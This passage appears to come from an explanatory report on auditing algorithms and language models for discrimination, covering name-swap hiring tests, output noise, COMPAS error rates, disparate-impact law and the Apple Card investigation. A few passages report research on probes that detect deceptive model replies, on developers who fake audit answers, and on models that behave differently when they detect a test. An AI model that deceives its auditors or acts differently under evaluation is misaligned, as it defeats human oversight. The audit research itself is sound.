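Paired CVs work well when software judges each application separately. Systems that choose adverts, videos or job recommendations also respond to a user's past activity, so researchers write programs that open accounts or browsers, build up a history for each, and record what the system shows. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta set the gender of simulated browsers in Google's advertising settings, then had them visit job sites. The browsers set to male received an advert for a coaching service for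 highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times, and those set to female received it 318 times.

Because the researchers assigned the genders at random, they could show that the gender setting affected the adverts, but not who was responsible. The coaching service might have targeted men, Google's software might have shown the advert to more men because men clicked more often, or other advertisers might have outbid the service to reach women. Fake accounts also behave more simply than people do, so the size of the effect on real users may differ.

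Researchers can collect a system's public outputs without giving it any inputs. They use a program to record search results, rankings, prices or a chatbot's public posts, with the time of each. These records can prove that a system published something harmful, even if the company later deletes it. They are weaker evidence of why it happened. If few of the first 2,000 candidates recommended by a recruitment site are over 50, its software may be biased, or few people over 50 may have signed up.

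Donated data shows what happened to real users. Volunteers may install a browser extension that records what they see, download their own account data, or forward letters and emails. Ruth could collect rejection emails and ages from other applicants to the hospital. The emails might show that many older people were rejected in the middle of the night. But she could not calculate a selection rate from them, because people who feel wronged are more likely to volunteer. In GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, the reporter Hilke Schellmann calls crowdsourcing a "last resort" because it takes so much work.

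Journalists often start with a smaller test. GIJN describes how Gianluca Mauro uploaded a shirtless photo of himself to a Microsoft image classifier, which rated it 22% "racy". When he put on a bra, the rating rose to 97%. This pair of photos shows that the classifier responded strongly to the bra, but it would take many more photos to show how it treats pictures of women in general.

### When the same input gives different answers

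A language model may give different answers to exactly the same question. Services usually have it choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, but small differences in how the computers do the calculation can still change the answer.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens in medical decisions. They gave a model 16 invented patients, ran each case ten times without changing anything, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe an opioid. They then compared every pair of runs for each case. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. At temperature 0, three of the four models on local machines became consistent,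 but a model accessed over the internet did not.

So if a tester changes a patient's race and 8% of the decisions change, race may have had no effect at all. The opposite mistake is just as easy. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise + δ²

where noise is how often two runs of the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions, and δ is the difference in the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model prescribes an opioid to a White patient in 50% of runs and to an otherwise identical Black patient in 60%. Two runs for the White patient disagree 50% of the time, and two runs for the Black patient 48%. The average is 49%. One run for each patient gives a disagreement rate of 50%, only one point higher, although the difference in treatment is ten points.

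McNemar's test is better at finding such a difference because it accounts for direction. In 1,000 pairs like these, the model would prescribe the opioid to only the Black patient about 300 times and to only the White patient about 200 times. The test can still miss effects that go in opposite directions for different patients and cancel out.

Auditors can also repeat each test and take the majority answer. Doing this over five runs removed 39% of the noise in the main model that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied. But if a hospital runs its software only once per applicant, the majority answer is more consistent than the results applicants get, so the auditor should report the single-run results as well.

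### Swapping names in 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models using 6,006 real job advertisements. For each advertisement they invented four pairs of candidates, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

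| Model | Only the White name got a "yes" | Only the Black name got a "yes" | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 in favour of Black names, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14 in favour of Black names, not significant |

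GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 12% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences almost cancelled out. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured White ones. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The researchers conclude that the bias reversed between model generations, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they have little evidence about older models.

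They also tested the models on their own, with only a short instruction. An employer's screening product may combine the same model with different instructions, a scoring system and a human recruiter, so it may produce a different gap or none.

The format of the question might also affect the result. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models respond to requests for charitable aid, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 basic profiles in each field with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

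They did not find it. One or two of their 36 planned comparisons would probably look significant by chance, and none remained significant after they corrected for that. The advantage for Black names in ratings was 0.047 points on a five-point scale, about half the 0.090 in *FairFund-Bench*. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the earlier study for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

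The reversal does not refute the original result. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original aid requests, both effects pointed in the same direction as before, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. They also allowed ties in their own rankings, whereas the earlier audits forced models to choose. The reversal may depend on the aid requests, the forced choice, or both.

Young and Matthews got a similar null result in medicine. They varied the race and sex of patients in pain across 17 models with various settings, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Their estimates for pain ratings were precise enough to rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker. Their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so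 it cannot show that the models treated patients equally.

### Wording, realism and silent updates

The order in which a test lists candidates can change its result. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models ranked the first candidate on a list 0.11 places higher on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who always lists the White name first could mistake this for racial bias, so auditors have to vary the order.

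One test of wording at first seemed to reverse the racial gap, but the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference from 0.32 points to 0.01. Two rephrasings of the instructions had no detectable effect in that experiment, but it covered only hiring, and other studies have found that framing matters a great deal.

Test results also depend on how the tester signals race or sex. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, previous conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". Young and Matthews report that these cues change a model's responses in only partly overlapping ways, and can lead to opposite conclusions about who is at a disadvantage. A test that uses only names therefore doesn't show how a model treats an applicant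 who writes in a minority dialect, which may be quite different.

Test inputs also tend to be tidier than real ones. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that simple instructions against bias worked in controlled tests but failed after the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Unrealistic inputs may also allow a model to detect that it is being tested, and some systems then behave differently.

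Even a realistic test can go out of date without anyone noticing. A provider can replace the model behind a service while keeping its name, and a vendor can change its instructions or cut-off overnight. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly distinguished prime from composite numbers 84% of the time, while the June version did so 51% of the time. If the hospital's vendor updated its model in May, a test in June might provide no evidence about a rejection in April.

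Testers can limit this problem by recording the date, the exact version (if the service discloses it), the settings and every raw output. They can also run a fixed set of inputs at the start and end of the test. If the answers differ by more than they normally vary, the system probably changed in between. GIJN suggests asking vendors whether other customers still use an earlier version. One of those customers might still have the software that scored Ruth.

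### When more queries can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors who cannot see inside a model could make up for this with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was.

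| Task | Models under audit | Queries or replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average results | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate |
| Detect whether a developer has swapped in the answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100–3,000 per model |

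In the first task, access to the model's internal values made little difference. It reduced the average error by 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with 2 to 10 points for a larger probe. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe was large enough to use them. Internal access added little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

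The second task imitates a dishonest developer. The auditor sends in one applicant's data, and the developer returns the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or number of queries, because a false "no" looks exactly like a real one. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06 and the first internal layer another 0.05.

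Lie detection fell in between. The researchers used replies in which the models had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. On the same scale, probes without access to internal layers reached 0.90 with 3,000 replies. Probes with access to one internal layer reached 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers and larger probes added almost nothing. Extra data therefore made up for most of the missing access on average, and for all of it on Mistral.

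But the probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from training. For one kind, where a model gives a different answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. More data often slightly worsened results on new kinds of lies, and more access sometimes did too.

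These results partly support the 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who sees only final answers cannot tell whether a developer is faking them one by one. The argument looks weaker for average differences between groups, as long as the answers are genuine. Goyal and colleagues did not test the part about rare faults.

The experiments on fairness and manipulation also differ greatly from a real audit. The classifiers had only five inputs and used artificial data. The fairness probes were trained on 1,155 other models whose gaps the researchers already knew, which nobody auditing the hospital's software would have. The charts comparing combinations of resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so the probes look better than they would for an auditor with one attempt. The study is better evidence of which resources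 help with which task than of how many queries a real auditor needs.

### Terms of service and legal threats

Outside testers often break a company's rules. Many websites prohibit fake accounts and automated data collection, and job application forms commonly require applicants to certify that their answers are true. AI developers may also ban attempts to get around a model's safeguards, even though a researcher may have to try this to test whether the safeguards work. The company can close the tester's account, which may end the study, or sue for breach of contract.

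American researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Sandvig and others challenged it in court because they wanted to test websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington concluded that violating a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. The following year, the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who misused a database.

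These rulings do not protect testers from contract claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the data company hiQ had probably not broken the hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. A university might survive such a claim, but a freelance journalist might drop the story after the first lawyer's letter.

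Researchers who test a platform from the outside risk action by its owner even when volunteers consent to share their data. Researchers at New York University asked Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts they saw. Facebook told the researchers to stop in 2020 and disabled their accounts in 2021, saying that it had to protect users' privacy. Also in 2021, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram that relied on donated data, because it feared legal action by Facebook.

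In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Each promise would cover only the company that makes it, so a researcher testing a hiring product might need separate promises from the model's developer, the vendor and the employer.

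The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to collect public data from very large online platforms and search engines. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing this access. A vendor of résumé-screening software is probably too small for these rules to apply, and its scores are not public.

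## Measuring bias in a system's decisions

The hospital's own records show how its screening software treated real applicants. In the earlier example, 15% of the 400 applicants over 40 went forward, compared with 30% of the 600 younger ones. To use such records as evidence of bias, an analyst has to measure the gap, work out whether chance could have produced it, and check that the two groups were comparable.

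### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The simplest measure is the ratio of selection rates, the lower divided by the higher. For the hospital it is 15/30, or 0.5. American enforcement agencies have applied the four-fifths rule to this ratio since 1978. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule doesn't cover age, so Ruth could use it only as an informal guide.

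*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) calls the rule intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. The result depends heavily on whether the analyst compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. If software advances 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.98, which passes easily. Yet the software rejects members of the second group twice as often.

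The ratio also ignores how many people applied. For that, analysts use the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator, called the standard error, is the typical size of gap that chance alone would produce. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The hospital's z is 0.15/0.0276, or about 5.4, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap.

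The ratio and the z-test can disagree, as three invented cases show.

| Selection rates | People per group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 23% | 100 | 0.77 | Fails | 1.1 |
| 30% and 23% | 1,000 | 0.77 | Fails | 3.5 |
| 50% and 48% | 10,000 | 0.96 | Passes | 2.8 |

With 100 people per group, the standard error is 0.062, nearly as large as the gap of 0.07. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 19-percentage-point disadvantage for the second group to a 5-point advantage. The software fails the four-fifths rule, but these records don't establish whether it is biased.

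With 1,000 people per group, chance would produce the same gap in rates less than once in a thousand times. The software therefore almost certainly advances the two groups at different rates, though the result doesn't show why.

In the last case the gap is probably real too, since chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 200 times. But it is small, plausibly between 0.6 and 3.4 points. A statistical test can't show whether a gap of that size matters. It amounts to about 200 people in a group of 10,000, and the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule allow agencies to act on a difference below the rule's threshold if it is both statistically and practically significant.

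### Disparate impact in American law

A legal claim requires more than a significant gap. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed an employer's requirement that applicants have a high school diploma and pass a general intelligence test. Both criteria disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was closely related to job performance. The court held that they violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

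Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

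The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, wants to narrow all three. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, it concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those with the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and so pressure employers to base decisions on race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which abandoned the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The office reads the law as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and as presuming that tests are related to the job.

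Courts don't have to accept this opinion. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that it contradicts Title VII and decades of court rulings, and cannot change the law. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* advises employers that the Supreme Court's precedent and the 1991 statute still stand, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. State and local laws also remain in force, according to National Law Review. Some places, such as California, have broader standards, and some rules require audits of automated decisions.

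Federal agencies are nevertheless moving away from the guidelines. OPM, the government's personnel office, has removed them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them. Three years earlier, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how to assess adverse impact in hiring tools that use AI.

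Federal agencies have also retreated from disparate impact outside hiring. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from the federal regulation on equal credit, though it is unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the test had been in the regulation since 1977, and its removal follows an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

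Ruth would sue under the federal age discrimination law, which the opinion on Title VII doesn't directly address. But she would be wise not to count on the EEOC to make a statistical case for her.

### COMPAS and two meanings of "biased"

Selection rates show how often each group got the favourable decision, but not whether those decisions were right. If a system predicts an event, analysts can also check whether it happened and compare the system's mistakes across groups. The best-known dispute about such a comparison concerns COMPAS, a program from Northpointe that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime.

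In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, excluding traffic tickets and some minor offences.

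COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 as low risk. The journalists grouped all higher scores together. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, including these Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low-risk score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
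| No new arrest, low-risk score | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** | 51% | 39% |
| **False positive rate (FPR)** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate (FNR)** | 28% | 48% |
| **Positive predictive value (PPV)** | 63% | 59% |

The base rate is the share of a group who had a new arrest. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* a new arrest who had a higher-risk score, which was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* a new arrest who had a low-risk score. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a higher-risk score who had a new arrest.

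ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have higher-risk scores. Northpointe disputed the analysis in a statement quoted in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* and later published a longer reply. The company argued that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both races, and that comparing false positive rates was misleading when the groups had different base rates.

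ProPublica's own figures support the company on predictive accuracy. The positive predictive values were close, at 63% and 59%. COMPAS also gave a defendant who reoffended a higher score than one who didn't about 62% of the time for each race, which is a mediocre result.

Both sides could be right because the four measures depend on one another. Let p be the base rate. As a share of everyone scored, the true positives (people with a new arrest and a higher-risk score) are p × (1 − FNR). For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the false positives as a share of everyone. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of people without a new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

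FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in an analysis of the dispute. It means that if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates have to differ. Take two invented groups with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4:

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 300 | 180 |
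| New arrest, low-risk score | 200 | 120 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 200 | 120 |
| No new arrest, low-risk score | 300 | 580 |
| **False positive rate** | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The software produces this result without treating people differently by race. To lower the false positive rate from 40% to 17% in the group with the higher base rate without changing the PPV, the software would have to miss 74% of that group's future reoffenders instead of 40%.

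The Broward figures fit the formula, which gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. With the Black group's base rate but their own PPV and FNR, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of about 38%, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

Anyone who calls COMPAS biased or fair has to say by which measure, and calculation can't show which measure to use. A judge sees only a score, and needs a given score to mean the same risk for every defendant. A defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate, because a wrongly high score could lead to months in jail before trial.

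### Later critiques of ProPublica's analysis

ProPublica released its data, which let other people check its work. *Predicting Crime*, an online statistics lesson, recreates the main table from the same 7,214 records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in the data. ProPublica had required two full years of follow-up for people with no new arrest, but had kept some reoffenders who had been scored too recently to have two years of follow-up, so the data contained too many reoffenders.

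The error of including too many people with a new arrest inflates the base rates and the positive predictive values, which are calculated from groups that include people with and without one. It barely changes the disputed error rates, because ProPublica calculated the false positive rate only from people without a new arrest and the false negative rate only from people with one.

Another critique concerns ProPublica's separate estimate that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk score, after accounting for age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula from public data. Its analysis suggests that the score has a curved relationship with age and need not depend on race once that curve is taken into account. ProPublica had sorted people into three age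 bands, so its model treated a 26-year-old the same as a 44-year-old. If the Black defendants within a band were younger on average than the white ones, some of the effect of age could have looked like an effect of race.

This weakens the 45% estimate but does not change the error rates in the table. The reconstruction is also an inference, because Northpointe did not disclose its calculations. That secrecy became an issue in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

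### When the recorded outcome is biased

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used arrests to measure reoffending. But an arrest also depends on where the police patrol and whom they stop. Suppose 40 out of 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and the police arrest 30 in one group and 20 in the other. The records will show base rates of 30% and 20%, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Software that predicted those arrests perfectly would look accurate but would reproduce the difference in policing.

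If this happened in Broward County, some Black defendants whom ProPublica counted as correct predictions would not have been arrested again had they been white. The company's defence would then be weaker than a PPV of 63% suggests. An earlier study of another risk score, which ProPublica quotes, raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts measurements of "true" recidivism. The Broward records can't show whether this happened there, because they include only crimes the police knew about.

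Hiring data also lack outcomes for rejected applicants. The hospital can check how its new employees performed, but it will never know how Ruth would have done. This means it can estimate the software's positive predictive value but not its false negative rate. Even its performance data on the people it hired may come from managers' ratings. If those managers underrate older staff, software that rejects older applicants will seem accurate.

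### Comparing the right people

The hospital's gap of 15 points has a z of 5.4, yet it could vanish in a fairer comparison. Suppose the 1,000 applicants had applied for two kinds of job:

| | Applicants over 40 who advanced | Younger applicants who advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll jobs | 32 of 320 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Porter jobs | 28 of 80 (35%) | 168 of 480 (35%) |
| **All jobs** | 60 of 400 (15%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

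Within each job, the two groups did equally well. Older people fared worse overall because most of them applied for the jobs that were harder to get. The z-test correctly ruled out chance, but it can't rule out a difference in which jobs the two groups applied for.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a comparison with a similar weakness. An Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite, while the workers in its other, better jobs were mostly white. This did not show how the company had treated qualified people who wanted the better jobs. The court also required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that Congress overrode a different part of the ruling in 1991 but left this requirement in place.

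If there are many relevant differences, analysts use regression, a method that estimates how much of a gap remains among people who are alike in other recorded respects. In simplified form,

result = a + b × (over 40) + c × (job) + d × (qualifications) + …

where b is the remaining difference between older and younger applicants. If the analyst leaves out something important, such as the job in this example, b may show bias that isn't there.

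An analyst can also adjust for too many variables. Suppose the software marks down anyone who graduated more than 20 years ago. A regression that adjusts for graduation year would compare older applicants mainly with other people who graduated long ago, and b could fall to zero because the adjustment removed the mechanism that disadvantaged them. The same thing can happen if the analyst adjusts for a "career potential" rating produced by the same software. Much of the argument over a regression is therefore about which variables belong in it, and a reader who sees only the final number can't judge that.

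### When nobody recorded race or age

All of these comparisons require the analyst to know who belongs to which group. Many employers don't record applicants' ages, and missing ages are a problem in Mobley's case against Workday. US law generally bars lenders from asking credit card applicants about their race or sex. Analysts then have to guess sex from first names, or age from graduation years, although someone who finished a degree at 45 would seem about twenty years younger than they are.

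American analysts often estimate a person's race from their surname and address, a method known as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the applicant's neighbourhood has a share of the country's Black population four times its share of the white population. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the applicant is Black.

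Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make the gap between the groups look smaller. If the true selection rates of two equally large groups are 30% and 20%, and the analyst puts a random fifth of each group into the other, the measured rates will be 28% and 22%. The measured gap is then 6 points instead of 10, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.79 instead of 0.67.

But this method's mistakes aren't random. It is more likely to class Black applicants as white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If those applicants also have higher incomes, and the software favours high incomes, counting them as white can make the gap look larger than it is. A careful analyst will repeat the calculation on a sample of people whose race is known and report how much the result changes.

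The US government may also stop collecting figures on company workforces. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July to propose ending a 1966 requirement that companies with at least 100 employees report the race and sex of their staff each year. In its formal notice, the EEOC (2026) also proposed dropping the related record-keeping rules. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said the change would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers.

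These reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a selection rate. But Olson and Savage report that the EEOC has used them to set enforcement priorities and to inform some of its investigations.

### Testing until something turns up

An analyst who checks enough groups, jobs and software versions will eventually find a statistically significant gap, even if the software is fair. In 20 independent tests of fair software, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 20 must be significant at the 0.25% level. This only works if the analyst discloses every test. A vendor could also run 20 tests and publish only the one that makes its product look fair.

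ProPublica's analysis contains both a strong result of this kind and a weak one. For the weak one, the journalists tested whether a high score was associated with a smaller increase in the risk of a new arrest for Black defendants than for white ones. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, was 0.057. They called this "almost" significant and still concluded that the score performed differently by race. The term for this difference was one of ten such terms in the model, and a similar test of the COMPAS score for violent crime found no significant difference.

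The gap in false positive rates has much stronger support. Its z-score is about 13, which would remain statistically significant after a correction for thousands of tests.

### The Apple Card investigation

On 7 November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate* identifies him as David Heinemeier Hansson. According to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had been offered ten times his wife's limit, even though the couple had no separate accounts or assets.

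Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, reviewed both cases and raised the women's limits to match their husbands' within days. New York's financial regulator opened an investigation that month, as Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021) recounts.

The complaints resembled paired tests, but the spouses were not matched as the invented CVs were, since two people can share a bank account and still have different credit histories. The investigators therefore needed data on many other applicants. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), they obtained the bank's records on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. They analysed the records with regression, read several thousand pages of documents, interviewed people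 who had complained, and had the bank explain the decision behind each complaint sent to the department.

The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could explain each decision with factors such as income, debt, credit score and missed payments. Where spouses complained, the two typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one was named on the mortgage. The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, including a rule, since dropped, that made customers wait six months to appeal against their credit limit.

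The regulator's analysis of Apple Card is much better evidence than two couples' tweets. The regulator had records that no journalist could have obtained, and with so many applicants even a small gap should have been distinguishable from chance. But it did not publish its regression coefficients or list the variables it adjusted for. It also did not explain how it identified applicants' sex, or whether it compared approvals, credit limits or both. Outsiders found the error in ProPublica's data because they could download the data, but nobody outside the investigation can check the Apple Card result in the same way.

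The sample also probably excluded Hansson and his wife, the couple who started the controversy. New York isn't a community property state, but they lived in one, where spouses generally own jointly what they acquire during the marriage. The finding covers the card's first few months in New York, so it can't show how the bank treated applicants elsewhere or later.

The department compared women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics". Lenders may lawfully rely on credit history, so adjusting for it makes sense in a test of whether the bank broke the law. But the department acknowledges that credit scores can reflect past discrimination. If a couple put their mortgage in the husband's name, his credit history grows and his wife's does not. A regression that compares her only with men who have equally short histories will leave that disadvantage out of the result. To find out whether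 the card offered women less credit overall, a researcher would need the unadjusted approval rates and average limits for women and men, which the department did not publish.

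## Obtaining the records that companies hold

New York's regulator could investigate the Apple Card because it had the power to demand the bank's records. Ruth doesn't have that power, but if she sues in an American court, she can ask for records through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other. Under the federal rules, the evidence must be relevant to her claim, and the burden of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Her complaint must also contain enough facts to make discrimination plausible, or it won't survive a motion to dismiss.

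### Needing evidence to get evidence

Ruth needs the hospital's logs to show that the software marked her down for her age. To get them, she has to persuade a judge that they would help prove her case, but the best evidence of that is in the logs. Cen and colleagues call this circular problem the "privatization of proof", in which a company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that nobody can give without seeing it.

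An outside clue can sometimes help a plaintiff get past this problem, as the time of a rejection email did for Derek Mobley. But even with such a clue, Ruth would face other objections. The hospital might argue that she doesn't need the logs because it has already explained how the software works, or that a recruiter made the decision. The vendor might say that the records contain trade secrets or other people's private data, or that they would cost too much to produce. If Ruth sued only the hospital, the vendor would be an outsider to the case, and courts are more reluctant to make outsiders hand over evidence.

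Cen and colleagues found these arguments in cases from the United States and Canada, some of which involve older software rather than modern AI. They started with a casebook, news reports and cases they already knew, then followed the citations. Their review therefore shows how companies and agencies resist disclosure, but not how often they succeed.

### Secret source code in DNA cases

The exception is a group of criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses samples containing DNA from several people. It calculates how much more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. Its maker, Cybergenetics, keeps the source code (the program's written instructions) secret. Defendants have repeatedly asked to see it so their experts can look for errors.

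In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial court ordered disclosure, but an appeals court overturned the order. It reasoned that the defence expert already understood the method from patents and published articles, and that expert testimony and validation studies were enough to assess the reliability of the program, TrueAllele. Much of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

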